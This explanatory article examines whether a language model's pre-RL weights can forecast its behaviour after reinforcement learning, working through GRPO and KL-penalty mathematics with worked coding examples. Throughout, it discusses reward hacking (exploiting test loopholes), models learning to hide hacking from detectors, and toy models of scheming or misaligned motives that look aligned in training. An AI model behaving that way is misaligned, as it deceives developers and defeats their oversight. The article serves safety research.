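# Can a pretrained model's weights alone tell us how it will behave after reinforcement learning?

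## What is being claimed about pretrained weights and later behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant, a problem-solver or an agent that works with software tools. Much of this later training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

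The question is how much we can learn about a model's behaviour after RL by examining its weights beforehand. This matters mainly for safety, because some bad behaviours, such as cheating on tests, are rare before RL and become more common during it. A developer would like to know in advance which behaviours will do so.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model does not yet answer questions. If asked for the capital of Italy, it may continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions in its training data usually come in runs, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Midtraining continues on a smaller, hand-picked body of text, often heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to reply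 by training it to imitate example responses. Many developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers marked with the one people preferred. RL usually comes last.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on 100 billion. These stages and an extension to longer documents took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and everything afterwards took about nine days. RL has since taken up a larger share of training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection pretrained Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, in under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then spent four weeks on RL with about 10,500 GPUs.

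The sequence of training stages also varies. In their course on post-training, Lambert and Timbers contrast Tülu 3, which went through SFT, preference tuning and then RL, with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which applied RL directly to the base model. Developers can also train several models from one starting point. The Olmo team made a reasoning model, a chat model and a set of RL-only models from the same base. Reflection trained two specialist models from one midtrained checkpoint, each with its own SFT and RL, and then distilled both into the model it released.

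### One update, step by step

RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A rollout is one response, or one sequence of actions, that the model samples during RL. The reward is the score that the rollout receives, perhaps from a program that runs tests or from another language model with a marking guide. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm, and its update is simple enough to follow by hand:

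1. The system takes a prompt, say a programming problem, and samples a group of rollouts from the current policy. Suppose there are 16.
2. The grader scores each one. Suppose four pass the tests and get 1, and twelve fail and get 0.
3. The algorithm computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the average for the same prompt, divided by the spread of the group's scores:

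$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful rollouts become more probable and those in the failures less so. In the full objective, which *DAPO* (2025) sets out, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one step.
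5. The system moves on to other prompts and samples again, now from the changed policy.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all 16 rollouts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal apart from any KL penalty. In one coding environment in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the model could earn full marks by solving the problem or by writing its own weak test function and passing that. The second method is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. GRPO reinforces a successful hack as much as an honest solution with the same score, because the algorithm has no access to intentions.

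Many RL recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of RL. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses, so it still depends on where RL started.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability across possible continuations. It is high when many continuations are reasonably likely and near zero when the model gives almost the same response every time. When entropy collapses, the rollouts in a group look alike and the model stops trying alternatives.

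The training recipe is everything about an RL run other than the starting weights. It includes the environment mix (the tasks and their proportions), the reward, the algorithm, the penalties, settings such as the learning rate, and the length of the run. Deng and colleagues count the starting policy as part of the recipe, but we separate the two here so we can ask which one determines the outcome.

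### Why forecast from a model that is standing still?

Static analysis is the study of a fixed model's weights, activations (the internal values it computes as it processes input) or outputs, without running or modelling further training. Examples include sampling a base model a thousand times to count how often it cheats, and searching its activations for a representation of deceit.

Two recent forecasting methods do not need the target RL run, but they model training, so they fall outside the definition and their successes do not count as successes for static analysis. Deng and colleagues fit a simulator to a few small RL runs, then use it to simulate an untried recipe. Reflection's team measured how common a behaviour was at the SFT checkpoint and how highly the reward function scored it, then put both numbers into an equation for how GRPO changes behaviour over time.

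A forecast from the weights alone is attractive partly because RL is expensive. Nobody can run Beam's four weeks of RL twenty times and keep the best result. A forecast could also reduce risk by letting a developer change the plan before training starts. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, argues that later training may struggle to remove misaligned behaviour that a model picks up in RL, and that more advanced models might even protect such behaviour from removal. Preventing the behaviour during the run is also hard. Deng and colleagues note that loopholes become harder to close as training environments grow more complex, and that building a hack detector into the reward can teach the model to hide its hacking.

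### The model that enters RL is rarely the base model

The pre-RL checkpoint is the model at the moment RL starts. In most pipelines it differs a great deal from the base model. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* describes experiments in which midtraining altered more than 90% of a model's weights and RL only about 5%. (The share of weights that move is a poor guide to how far behaviour moves, so this does not make RL unimportant.)

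SFT can also add behaviours that RL later builds on. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer, but the model rarely did so at first, and GRPO cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears. The team therefore added an SFT set in which about two-thirds of the examples were abstentions, a decision nobody could have inferred from the pretrained weights.

In another case from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the team rewrote some of its SFT reasoning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. At the start of RL, the new checkpoint scored the same as the old one on an in-house conversation test, but its scores rose much faster under the same RL recipe.

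If a pre-RL checkpoint predicts final behaviour, the reason may be SFT rather than pretraining, since there is evidence that SFT determines many safety properties. The term "base" can also be misleading. Olmo 3 Base has already been midtrained on data that deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, so "RL from base" in that family means RL from a midtrained model.

### A different recipe or a different roll of the dice?

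RL learns from random samples, so its results can differ between runs. Geodesic illustrates this with a toy policy that has three actions, two of which earn the same top reward. Repeated runs start from the same point, with the two best actions equally likely, but end up favouring different ones because whichever action comes up more often early on gets more reinforcement. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduce the variation between runs.

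Results from real runs also vary with the random seed. Deng and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been post-trained and trained it ten times under each of eight recipes, changing only the seed between runs of the same recipe. They recorded when hacking first reached half of all rollouts. When they used five of a recipe's runs to estimate the median for the other five, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average.

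Variation between repeat runs can be large enough to hide the effect of changing the recipe. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. On its measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With only one run per reward, the comparison could have shown a large benefit from the faithfulness reward, a small benefit or a slight harm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues more generally that repeat runs of an unchanged recipe are the control condition, and found that they varied by about twice the error bar researchers usually quote.

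Some recipe effects easily meet this standard. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) changed which test cases the coding reward used. At 32 billion parameters, overall accuracy barely changed (61.7% against 61.6%), but more programs failed by running out of time or memory when the filter on test cases was stricter. That pattern held across three seeds at both 7 and 32 billion parameters.

### Three claims of rising strength

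People who say that pretrained weights do not fix later behaviour could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the outcome depends on the training recipe as well as the weights. It would be false if different recipes, started from the same checkpoint, produced models that differed no more than reruns of a single recipe. Such dependence is known to be possible. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a fine-tuned checkpoint that, after RL, answers one set of questions and refuses an identical set. Which set it answers depends on which one RL uses. They designed the checkpoint to do this, though, so the result is little evidence about ordinary models.

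A stronger, practical claim is that realistic recipes differ enough to change behaviour that matters. Realistic recipes are those a developer might choose for a working product, and behaviour that matters means things like reward hacking, honesty, the handling of harmful requests and conduct outside the training tasks, rather than a point or two on a benchmark. It would count against the claim if a range of ordinary recipes, run from one checkpoint with several seeds each, all led to similar rates of these behaviours, or if the differences disappeared on new prompts or with more training. A recipe that only delays hacking is an awkward case, because it changes the outcome only if the developer stops training before the hacking appears.

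The strongest claim is that analysis of the base model cannot predict behaviour after reinforcement learning unless the forecaster also models the training. A forecast from weights alone gives one answer per model, so if two training recipes take the same model to hacking rates of 10% and 90%, the forecast must miss at least one of them by 40 points or more. This argument weakens as the gap between recipes narrows. If most developers used similar recipes, or if hacking rates varied more between models than between recipes, a score taken from the base model could still rank the risks quite well.

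A measurement on base models would count against the forecasting claim if it predicted behaviour after RL about as well as methods that model the training process, across recipes and on models not used to develop it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) has evidence of roughly this kind. In its experiments, RL started from checkpoints saved during pretraining, so the starting points were true base models. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) on mathematics problems generally had a higher pass@k after RL. This is a success for static analysis, but a comparison across checkpoints mostly shows that weights matter. It leaves open whether recipes matter too, and it measures mathematical accuracy rather than misbehaviour.

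For misbehaviour, the obvious static measure, how often the model misbehaves before RL, predicts less well. Deng and colleagues found that a Qwen3 policy that hacked more often before RL could take longer to reach the point where hacking dominated. This is evidence against forecasting from outputs, but static analysis can also examine the model's internals. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with equal evaluation scores can learn from further training at different speeds, and that the difference lies in the weights, so analysing them might reveal it.

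It is also unclear how much of training a forecast needs to model. In the setting of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model has to switch actions after its own failures. Whether RL teaches the switch depends on a single number, the expected number of groups of attempts that contain a success with the new action. A forecaster can estimate this number before training, but needs to know the planned run as well as the model. A formula fitted to thirteen recipes predicted held-out recipes that lay between the others, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, so a forecaster who models training can still be wrong.

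## Why can the same weights lead to different behaviour?

A forecast needs the training recipe as well as the model, and a little mathematics shows why. One part of the mathematics describes the policy that RL would reach if it ran until no change could raise the objective. The other part describes how the probabilities of different behaviours change with each update. A forecaster needs both because real runs usually stop before reaching that final policy.

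### The destination under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, which is zero when the two policies are identical. For any β above zero, exactly one policy is best:

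$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the optimum multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any policy $\pi$ and work out its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Since $\log \pi^* = \log \pi_0 + r/\beta - \log Z$, the terms rearrange to

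$$J(\pi) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The objective came to language models from control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets its solution as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. The paper uses a pretrained model as the prior, but the algebra holds for any reference model, including an SFT checkpoint.

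Comparing two responses $a$ and $b$ removes $Z$ and leaves a formula simple enough to use by hand:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

The starting weights supply the first term on the right, and the recipe supplies the second. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that a small difference in reward can make one response far more likely than another. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, if two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is more than 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum.

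They also checked the formula in a small simulation. One cluster of responses had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but was rarer in the reference policy. The predicted switch between clusters was at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

### Almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward

The same equation can run backwards. Pick any target policy $\pi$ and set the reward to

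$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives $\pi$ back. Adding a constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change the optimum, because it raises the reward of every response to that prompt equally. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this inversion into a training method, which is why its subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model". Its reference model is the SFT checkpoint.

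The only condition is that the target and the starting model give non-zero probability to the same responses. Language models meet this condition almost automatically because their final layer gives every token some probability. So in theory, the starting weights rule out almost no target behaviour.

The rewards from the inversion need not be extreme. Suppose a model solves a coding problem honestly 70% of the time, exploits a loophole in the tests 5% of the time and fails the other 25%. With β = 0.05 and rewards of 0 for the honest solution, 0.13 for the exploit and 0.28 for the failure, the optimal policy fails 98% of the time. No developer would choose these rewards deliberately, but a buggy grader might produce similar ones.

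The starting weights constrain the trained behaviour more when the range of rewards is limited. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, training to the optimum can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. So even at β = 0.05, a behaviour that starts at one in a trillion stays rare however well the grader scores it, as long as a common alternative exists.

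### One starting model and several destinations

The same coding model now receives ordinary rewards. The honest solution passes 80% of the tests and scores 0.8, the exploit passes all of them and scores 1.0, and the failure scores 0. This example treats each behaviour as a single response to keep the arithmetic short. At β = 0.5, the three weights are 0.70 × e^1.6 ≈ 3.47, 0.05 × e^2 ≈ 0.37 and 0.25 × e^0 = 0.25. Dividing each by their sum gives the first row below.

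| β | Honest solution | Exploit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 65.4% | 34.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 20.4% | 79.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The starting model, the task and the grader are the same in every row, and only β differs. As β falls, the model goes from using the exploit occasionally to using it almost every time. The honest solution starts out 14 times as likely as the exploit, so the exploit overtakes it once 0.2/β exceeds log 14, or when β is below about 0.076.

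Changing the grader can have an even larger effect. If the grader detects the exploit and scores it 0, the exploit's share at the optimum falls to 1.3% at β = 0.5 and to less than one in a hundred million at β = 0.05. A grader that catches only 10% of exploits lowers their average reward to 0.9, which at β = 0.05 reduces their share from 80% to about 35%. If it catches 20%, the exploit earns no more than the honest solution, and its share falls to 6.7%.

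A forecaster with only the weights would know that the exploit starts at 5%, which is compatible with all of these outcomes.

### Pass/fail rewards leave the ending open

Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty, which sets β to zero. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy then always gives that response. In the example above, it would always use the exploit. Korbak and colleagues noted that even a perfect reward leads to this kind of collapse, because putting any probability on a slightly worse response lowers the expected reward.

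Many RL tasks have pass/fail rewards, though, and several responses can pass. Suppose the honest solution and the exploit both score 1. Then a policy that is always honest, a policy that always exploits, and every mixture of the two have an average reward of 1. Dymetman describes the objective as flat across this infinite set of optimal policies, so the objective does not single out any one of them.

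Even a tiny KL penalty breaks the tie. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the failing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up proportionally. In the example, that gives 93.3% honest solutions and 6.7% exploits, the same 14-to-1 ratio as at the start. GX-Chen and colleagues show more generally that, for any positive β, two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio at the optimum.

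This would help with forecasting from weights, because we could work out the ratio between passing behaviours in advance. But it holds only if the network can represent the filtered model, and Dymetman argues that real networks generally cannot. In a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them correct, one policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in nearly their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the second policy scores better, so training can favour passing more often over keeping the original proportions.

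### The route: probability times advantage

When the objective leaves the ending open, or the run stops early, the outcome depends on the steps in between. The simplest model of those steps has a handful of options, each with a logit $z_i$, the raw score that a softmax function converts into a probability:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move the logits in the direction that raises average reward fastest. To find that direction, write the average reward as $\bar R = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Raising $z_i$ by a small amount increases $\pi_i$ at rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and decreases every other $\pi_j$ at rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. Adding up the effects on reward gives

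$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

So each option's logit grows by its probability times its advantage. The advantage favours better options, and the probability appears because the algorithm learns only from the options it samples, and it samples common ones more often.

In the coding example with rewards of 0.8, 1.0 and 0, the average reward at the start is 0.61. The exploit has twice the advantage of the honest solution (0.39 against 0.19), but the honest solution is 14 times as common, so its logit grows almost seven times as fast as the exploit's. At first the exploit becomes less common, even though it has the highest reward.

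(GRPO's division by the spread of scores changes the speed of learning on a prompt but not the comparison between its options, because every rollout in the group has the same divisor.)

### Why the commoner of two equal options gains

When two options share the highest reward and at least one other option is worse, the two have equal advantages, but the more common one's logit grows faster, which makes it more common still. Barzdukas and colleagues proved this for continuous gradient ascent, where the steps are infinitely small and the gradient is exact. They showed that options below the highest reward eventually lose all their probability, and that among the options sharing the highest reward, the ratio of a more common option's probability to a rarer one's keeps increasing.

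Their proof of the second part uses a neat change of variable. Let $v_i = e^{-z_i}$, so that $v_i$ is small when an option is likely. The equation for the logits becomes

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -\frac{r_i - \bar R}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The right-hand side depends on the option only through its reward. For two equally rewarded options, $v_i$ and $v_j$ therefore fall at the same rate and the gap between them stays fixed at some number $c$. If option $i$ starts out commoner, $c$ is positive, and the ratio of probabilities is

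$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \frac{v_j}{v_i} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_i}$$

Because $v_i$ keeps falling as long as some probability remains on worse options, the ratio keeps rising.

In the pass/fail version of the coding problem, the honest solution starts 14 times as common as the exploit. According to the equations, by the time training has cut failures from 25% to 1%, the honest solution is about 75 times as common, and the exploit's share has dropped from 5% to 1.3%. The filtered model predicts 6.7%. An exploit can therefore become rarer without any detector if the honest solution scores just as well and starts out more common. If the exploit starts out more common, the honest solution can become rarer instead.

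In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same probability-times-advantage equation and conclude that collapse onto a single outcome is inevitable, whereas Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how probability ends up divided among equally good options. Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected reward, but a KL penalty changes the objective. It effectively lowers the reward of any option whose probability has risen above its starting value, and at the optimum this restores the original ratio between equally good options.

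The choice of algorithm also affects which behaviour emerges. Barzdukas and colleagues note that natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities rather than in the logits, keeps the ratio between equally rewarded options constant. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of the outcome that earned it, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. In their idealised analysis, this leads towards probabilities proportional to reward, whatever the starting proportions. With pass/fail rewards, the honest solution and the exploit would each end up at 50%, and with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 the split would be 44% to 56%.

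They tested this on a small grid task without a language model. The two-dimensional grid had four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an entropy bonus. The modified version found all four and came about nine times closer to the target distribution. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, roughly 30%.

### Honest work first, the exploit later

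Equal rewards are a special case. The first part of the proposition by Barzdukas and colleagues guarantees that, with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 and no KL penalty, the policy eventually settles on the exploit from any starting probability above zero. The starting probability still strongly affects what happens before then. The table shows the coding example under exact gradients with a learning rate of 0.1.

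| Updates | Honest solution | Exploit | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5.0% | 25% | 0.61 |
| 140 | 92% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 0.77 |
| 600 | 96% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 2,460 | 50% | 50% | 0.8% | 0.89 |
| 2,850 | 8% | 92% | 0.3% | 0.98 |

Early on, most of the available improvement comes from turning failures into honest solutions. Once few failures remain, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the honest solution has little advantage left and only the exploit can raise the score further. The exploit starts from 2.5%, so it grows slowly at first.

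The reward stays around 0.8 for well over a thousand updates, so a developer watching it might reasonably conclude that training had finished. Stopping there would produce a model that is honest 96% of the time, but continuing for about 2,000 more updates would produce one that exploits the tests 92% of the time, even though both started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same tasks with the same reward.

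Geodesic found the same pattern in a toy model with rewards of 0.8 for a faithful attempt and 1.0 for a hack. They chose these values because the model could solve only 80% of tasks honestly, while the hack always worked. Policies that started out equally likely to do either learned to hack. When the initial probability of hacking was low enough, the policy learned the faithful solution first but still switched to the hack after more updates.

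### Small samples can split identical runs

Everything so far assumes exact gradients. A real run estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, so the probability $\pi_i$ in the growth equation becomes the share of sampled rollouts that took option $i$. If each rollout has a 5% chance of containing an exploit, a group of eight rollouts on one prompt contains none about 66% of the time, and a group of 16 about 44%. Two runs can therefore start from the same weights, and one may reinforce the exploit at the first update while the other has no example of it to learn from.

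Geodesic's runs with two equally rewarded actions split in this way, and so did its small-batch runs in which hacking was rewarded more than faithful work. Some starting points that were safe under exact gradients, meaning the policy was still faithful when the run ended, became unsafe under sampling. In some of those runs, a few early hacks were enough to turn the policy towards hacking. A developer who wants high confidence in a faithful policy therefore needs a lower starting rate of hacking than the exact equations imply.

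How far this carries over to language models depends partly on whether an exploit is shared between prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues used 32 prompts per update with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts in all. An exploit that worked on every prompt and appeared 5% of the time would turn up about 13 times in such a batch, so chance would matter much less. At 0.1% it would be absent from about 77% of batches, and chance would matter a lot. (Behaviours too rare for a run to sample at all raise a separate problem about what RL can produce.)

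### When two motives earn the same reward

The options in these equations can be single responses or whole ways of behaving, each with its own average reward. Geodesic's last toy model replaces actions with three "cognitive patterns". One usually fails the task, an aligned one usually completes it, and a misaligned one completes it just as often in training but behaves differently elsewhere.

The reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, so the aligned and misaligned patterns have equal advantages, and whichever is more common at the start increases relative to the other. Geodesic ran three simulations with different starting mixes of the two patterns. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable, yet only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new setting.

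In this case, the starting weights determine something that the reward does not, which is a reason to study them. But the model's outputs on the training tasks may be a poor guide, because both patterns produce the same outputs. A forecaster would need to test the model on other tasks or find the difference in its activations.

Geodesic also describes how an honest motive could gain ground on a scheming one, even from a much smaller starting share. The scheming motive may occasionally lead the model to defect during training, which would lower its average reward. If training lasts long enough, small differences in reward can matter more than the starting shares.

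These models have three options and a separate logit for each, and Geodesic states that the models do not prove that language models behave this way. In a language model, billions of weights influence every response, so reinforcing one behaviour also changes others. Geodesic lists other ways of representing the policy, larger numbers of actions and training on several tasks as open questions.

### Is the argument trivial?

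A sceptic might reply that nobody thinks weights alone determine behaviour, and that a model will of course behave differently if it is trained on different things. The inversion in particular seems too general to be informative. The same algebra yields a reward that would train a chess engine to lose every game, and we learn nothing from that about the chess engines people build.

The sceptic is right that the inversion shows only that a reward exists, not that anyone would use it, so it cannot establish that realistic training recipes lead to different behaviour. It does rule out the claim that some property of the starting weights guarantees good behaviour whatever further training follows.

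According to the log-odds formula, a rarer behaviour overtakes a more common one when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of their starting ratio. If every developer who trained the coding model used the same grader and a β between 0.02 and 0.05, the exploit would always end up at 80% or more, and a forecaster could safely ignore the differences between recipes. Those differences would matter if some graders caught the exploit and others did not. We would need data on developers' actual recipes to know which case is closer to practice.

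Real training also gives the starting weights more influence than the idealised version does. Developers stop long before the optimum, which leaves the policy closer to where it began. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. Most developers also reward similar things, such as correct answers and working code, so the more unusual rewards that the inversion permits never arise.

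Experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) support this pull towards the starting point. In *RL's Razor*, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned checkpoint, with RL on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas SFT on the same prompts lowered them substantially. They argue that when many policies solve a task, RL tends towards the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, because it learns only from responses the model already produces.

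In the pass/fail coding example, this conflicts only slightly with the amplification result. The passing policy closest to the start is the filtered model, which keeps the original ratios. When failures have fallen to 1%, the RL policy's KL divergence from the start is 0.28, compared with a minimum of 0.24 at that pass rate and 3.0 for a policy that always used the exploit. So RL can stay close to the start by this measure and still cut the exploit's share to a fifth of what the filtered model would give.

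This closeness is less reassuring for rare behaviours, because KL divergence is an average over responses. A policy can stay near its starting point overall while a harmful behaviour goes from very rare to uncommon. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how well models retained general skills, not how often they hacked rewards. Their rewards also gave full marks to any correct answer, so no other behaviour could earn a higher score and so move the policy further from its starting point.

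Finite sampling helps preserve the starting behaviour when a competing behaviour is too rare to appear in the samples, but it adds variation between runs when the competing behaviour appears only occasionally.

The starting weights, the recipe and the random seed together still determine the outcome. An RL run is a computer program, so anyone who repeated it with identical inputs would get identical final weights. Those inputs include details such as the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and anything the grader takes from outside, such as human ratings or live web pages. But the starting weights are only one input among several, and the others can sometimes matter more.

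The equations also don't account for how training on some prompts changes the responses to others, which happens in a real network because all prompts share the same weights. An extreme case is the checkpoint that Barzdukas and colleagues built to refuse whichever set of questions RL left out. The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so under it a prompt with no reward attached would keep its original distribution of responses, and a forecaster could read the model's behaviour on that prompt from the starting weights.

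## How much do the training tasks change the result?

An experimenter can measure the effect of the tasks by starting several RL runs from one checkpoint and changing only the prompts. The clearest example is the checkpoint mentioned earlier, which was built to refuse whichever questions are left out of RL.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues began with a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, and 375 multiple-choice science questions from a benchmark called ARC-Easy. They made two versions of each question, one beginning with the label "Distribution: A" and the other with "Distribution: B". They wrote replies for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. Each reply opens with the character's name, which makes it easy to count how often each character appears.

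Each question had four replies, one for each combination of two characters and two labels, for a total of 1,500 SFT examples. After SFT, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half with either label.

The team then ran RL with GRPO on 480 prompts, all labelled A. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, regardless of the names. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. By the end, the model almost always replied as Alice. When the team ran RL on B questions instead, the model mostly replied as Bob and the scores reversed.

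The original Gemma model scored 65% on these questions, so RL on A brought back nearly all of its ability on one label. The ability presumably survives on the other label too, but Alice refuses to use it. (One might expect accuracy on A to double as Alice's share goes from half to all. The team measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely reply, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. Preliminary runs with ordinary sampling went from 0.30 to 0.60.)

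Accuracy on A questions ends at 63% or 0% depending on the training tasks, so no single forecast from the fine-tuned checkpoint alone could be right for both runs. But a forecaster who also knew which label RL would use could get both right without simulating training, by checking which character scores better on prompts with that label.

The result is robust within its own terms. The team repeated it on Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 3 27B Instruct, with five runs each. Accuracy on the trained label roughly doubled every time, reaching 92% in the largest model, and accuracy on the other label fell to zero every time. Other variants changed the construction itself:

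- Alice and Bob gave a specific wrong answer instead of refusing. Accuracy on the untrained label fell from 0.40 to 0.15. It stayed above zero because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably.
- The labels disappeared, and the two sets of tasks were science questions and reading-comprehension questions. RL on reading doubled accuracy there, from 17% to 34%, and cut science from 37% to 0.
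- The names disappeared, and the characters differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. RL on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, although the reward ignored language, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

Another experiment used years as labels, and each character answered questions up to its cutoff year and refused later ones. RL on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. This matters for developers who hope to keep a model well behaved by regularly retraining it on recent tasks.

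Barzdukas and colleagues describe their constructions as "deliberately simple and artificial". They could remove the labels or the names one at a time, but found it hard to make every part of the set-up more natural at once. All of these runs started from an instruction-tuned model that had gone through a further round of SFT. The characters came from SFT, so a forecaster examining the pretrained weights would not have found them.

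### What the tasks decide

RL samples and scores responses only to training prompts, so behaviour on other prompts changes only because the same weights handle all prompts. RL on A made the model more likely to open with Alice's name. This tendency carried over to B questions, where Alice refuses, and the run never penalised refusing a B question.

The tasks also determine which behaviours can appear. A model can't learn to tamper with tests unless some tasks give it access to them, and it can't learn when to ask for clarification if every request is complete.

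Difficulty matters as well, because a group of rollouts with identical scores gives GRPO no training signal. Reflection's team therefore chose factual questions that Beam sometimes answered correctly, sometimes answered wrongly and sometimes declined. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, these questions made up only about 3% of the RL mixture. Before RL, when Beam reasoned at length, it wrongly answered 41% of the test questions that it declined when reasoning briefly. After RL, it wrongly answered 12%. The rest of the mixture may have contributed to this drop, but the share of tasks that target a behaviour is evidently a poor guide to how much that behaviour will change.

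### Which skills carry over

Most experiments on natural tasks measure accuracy, and they show that training on one skill often changes others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with RL on six kinds of task, with 3,000 examples of each: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. Each training run used either one kind of task or all six together.

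The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it trained on something else, but it improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when it trained on them. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

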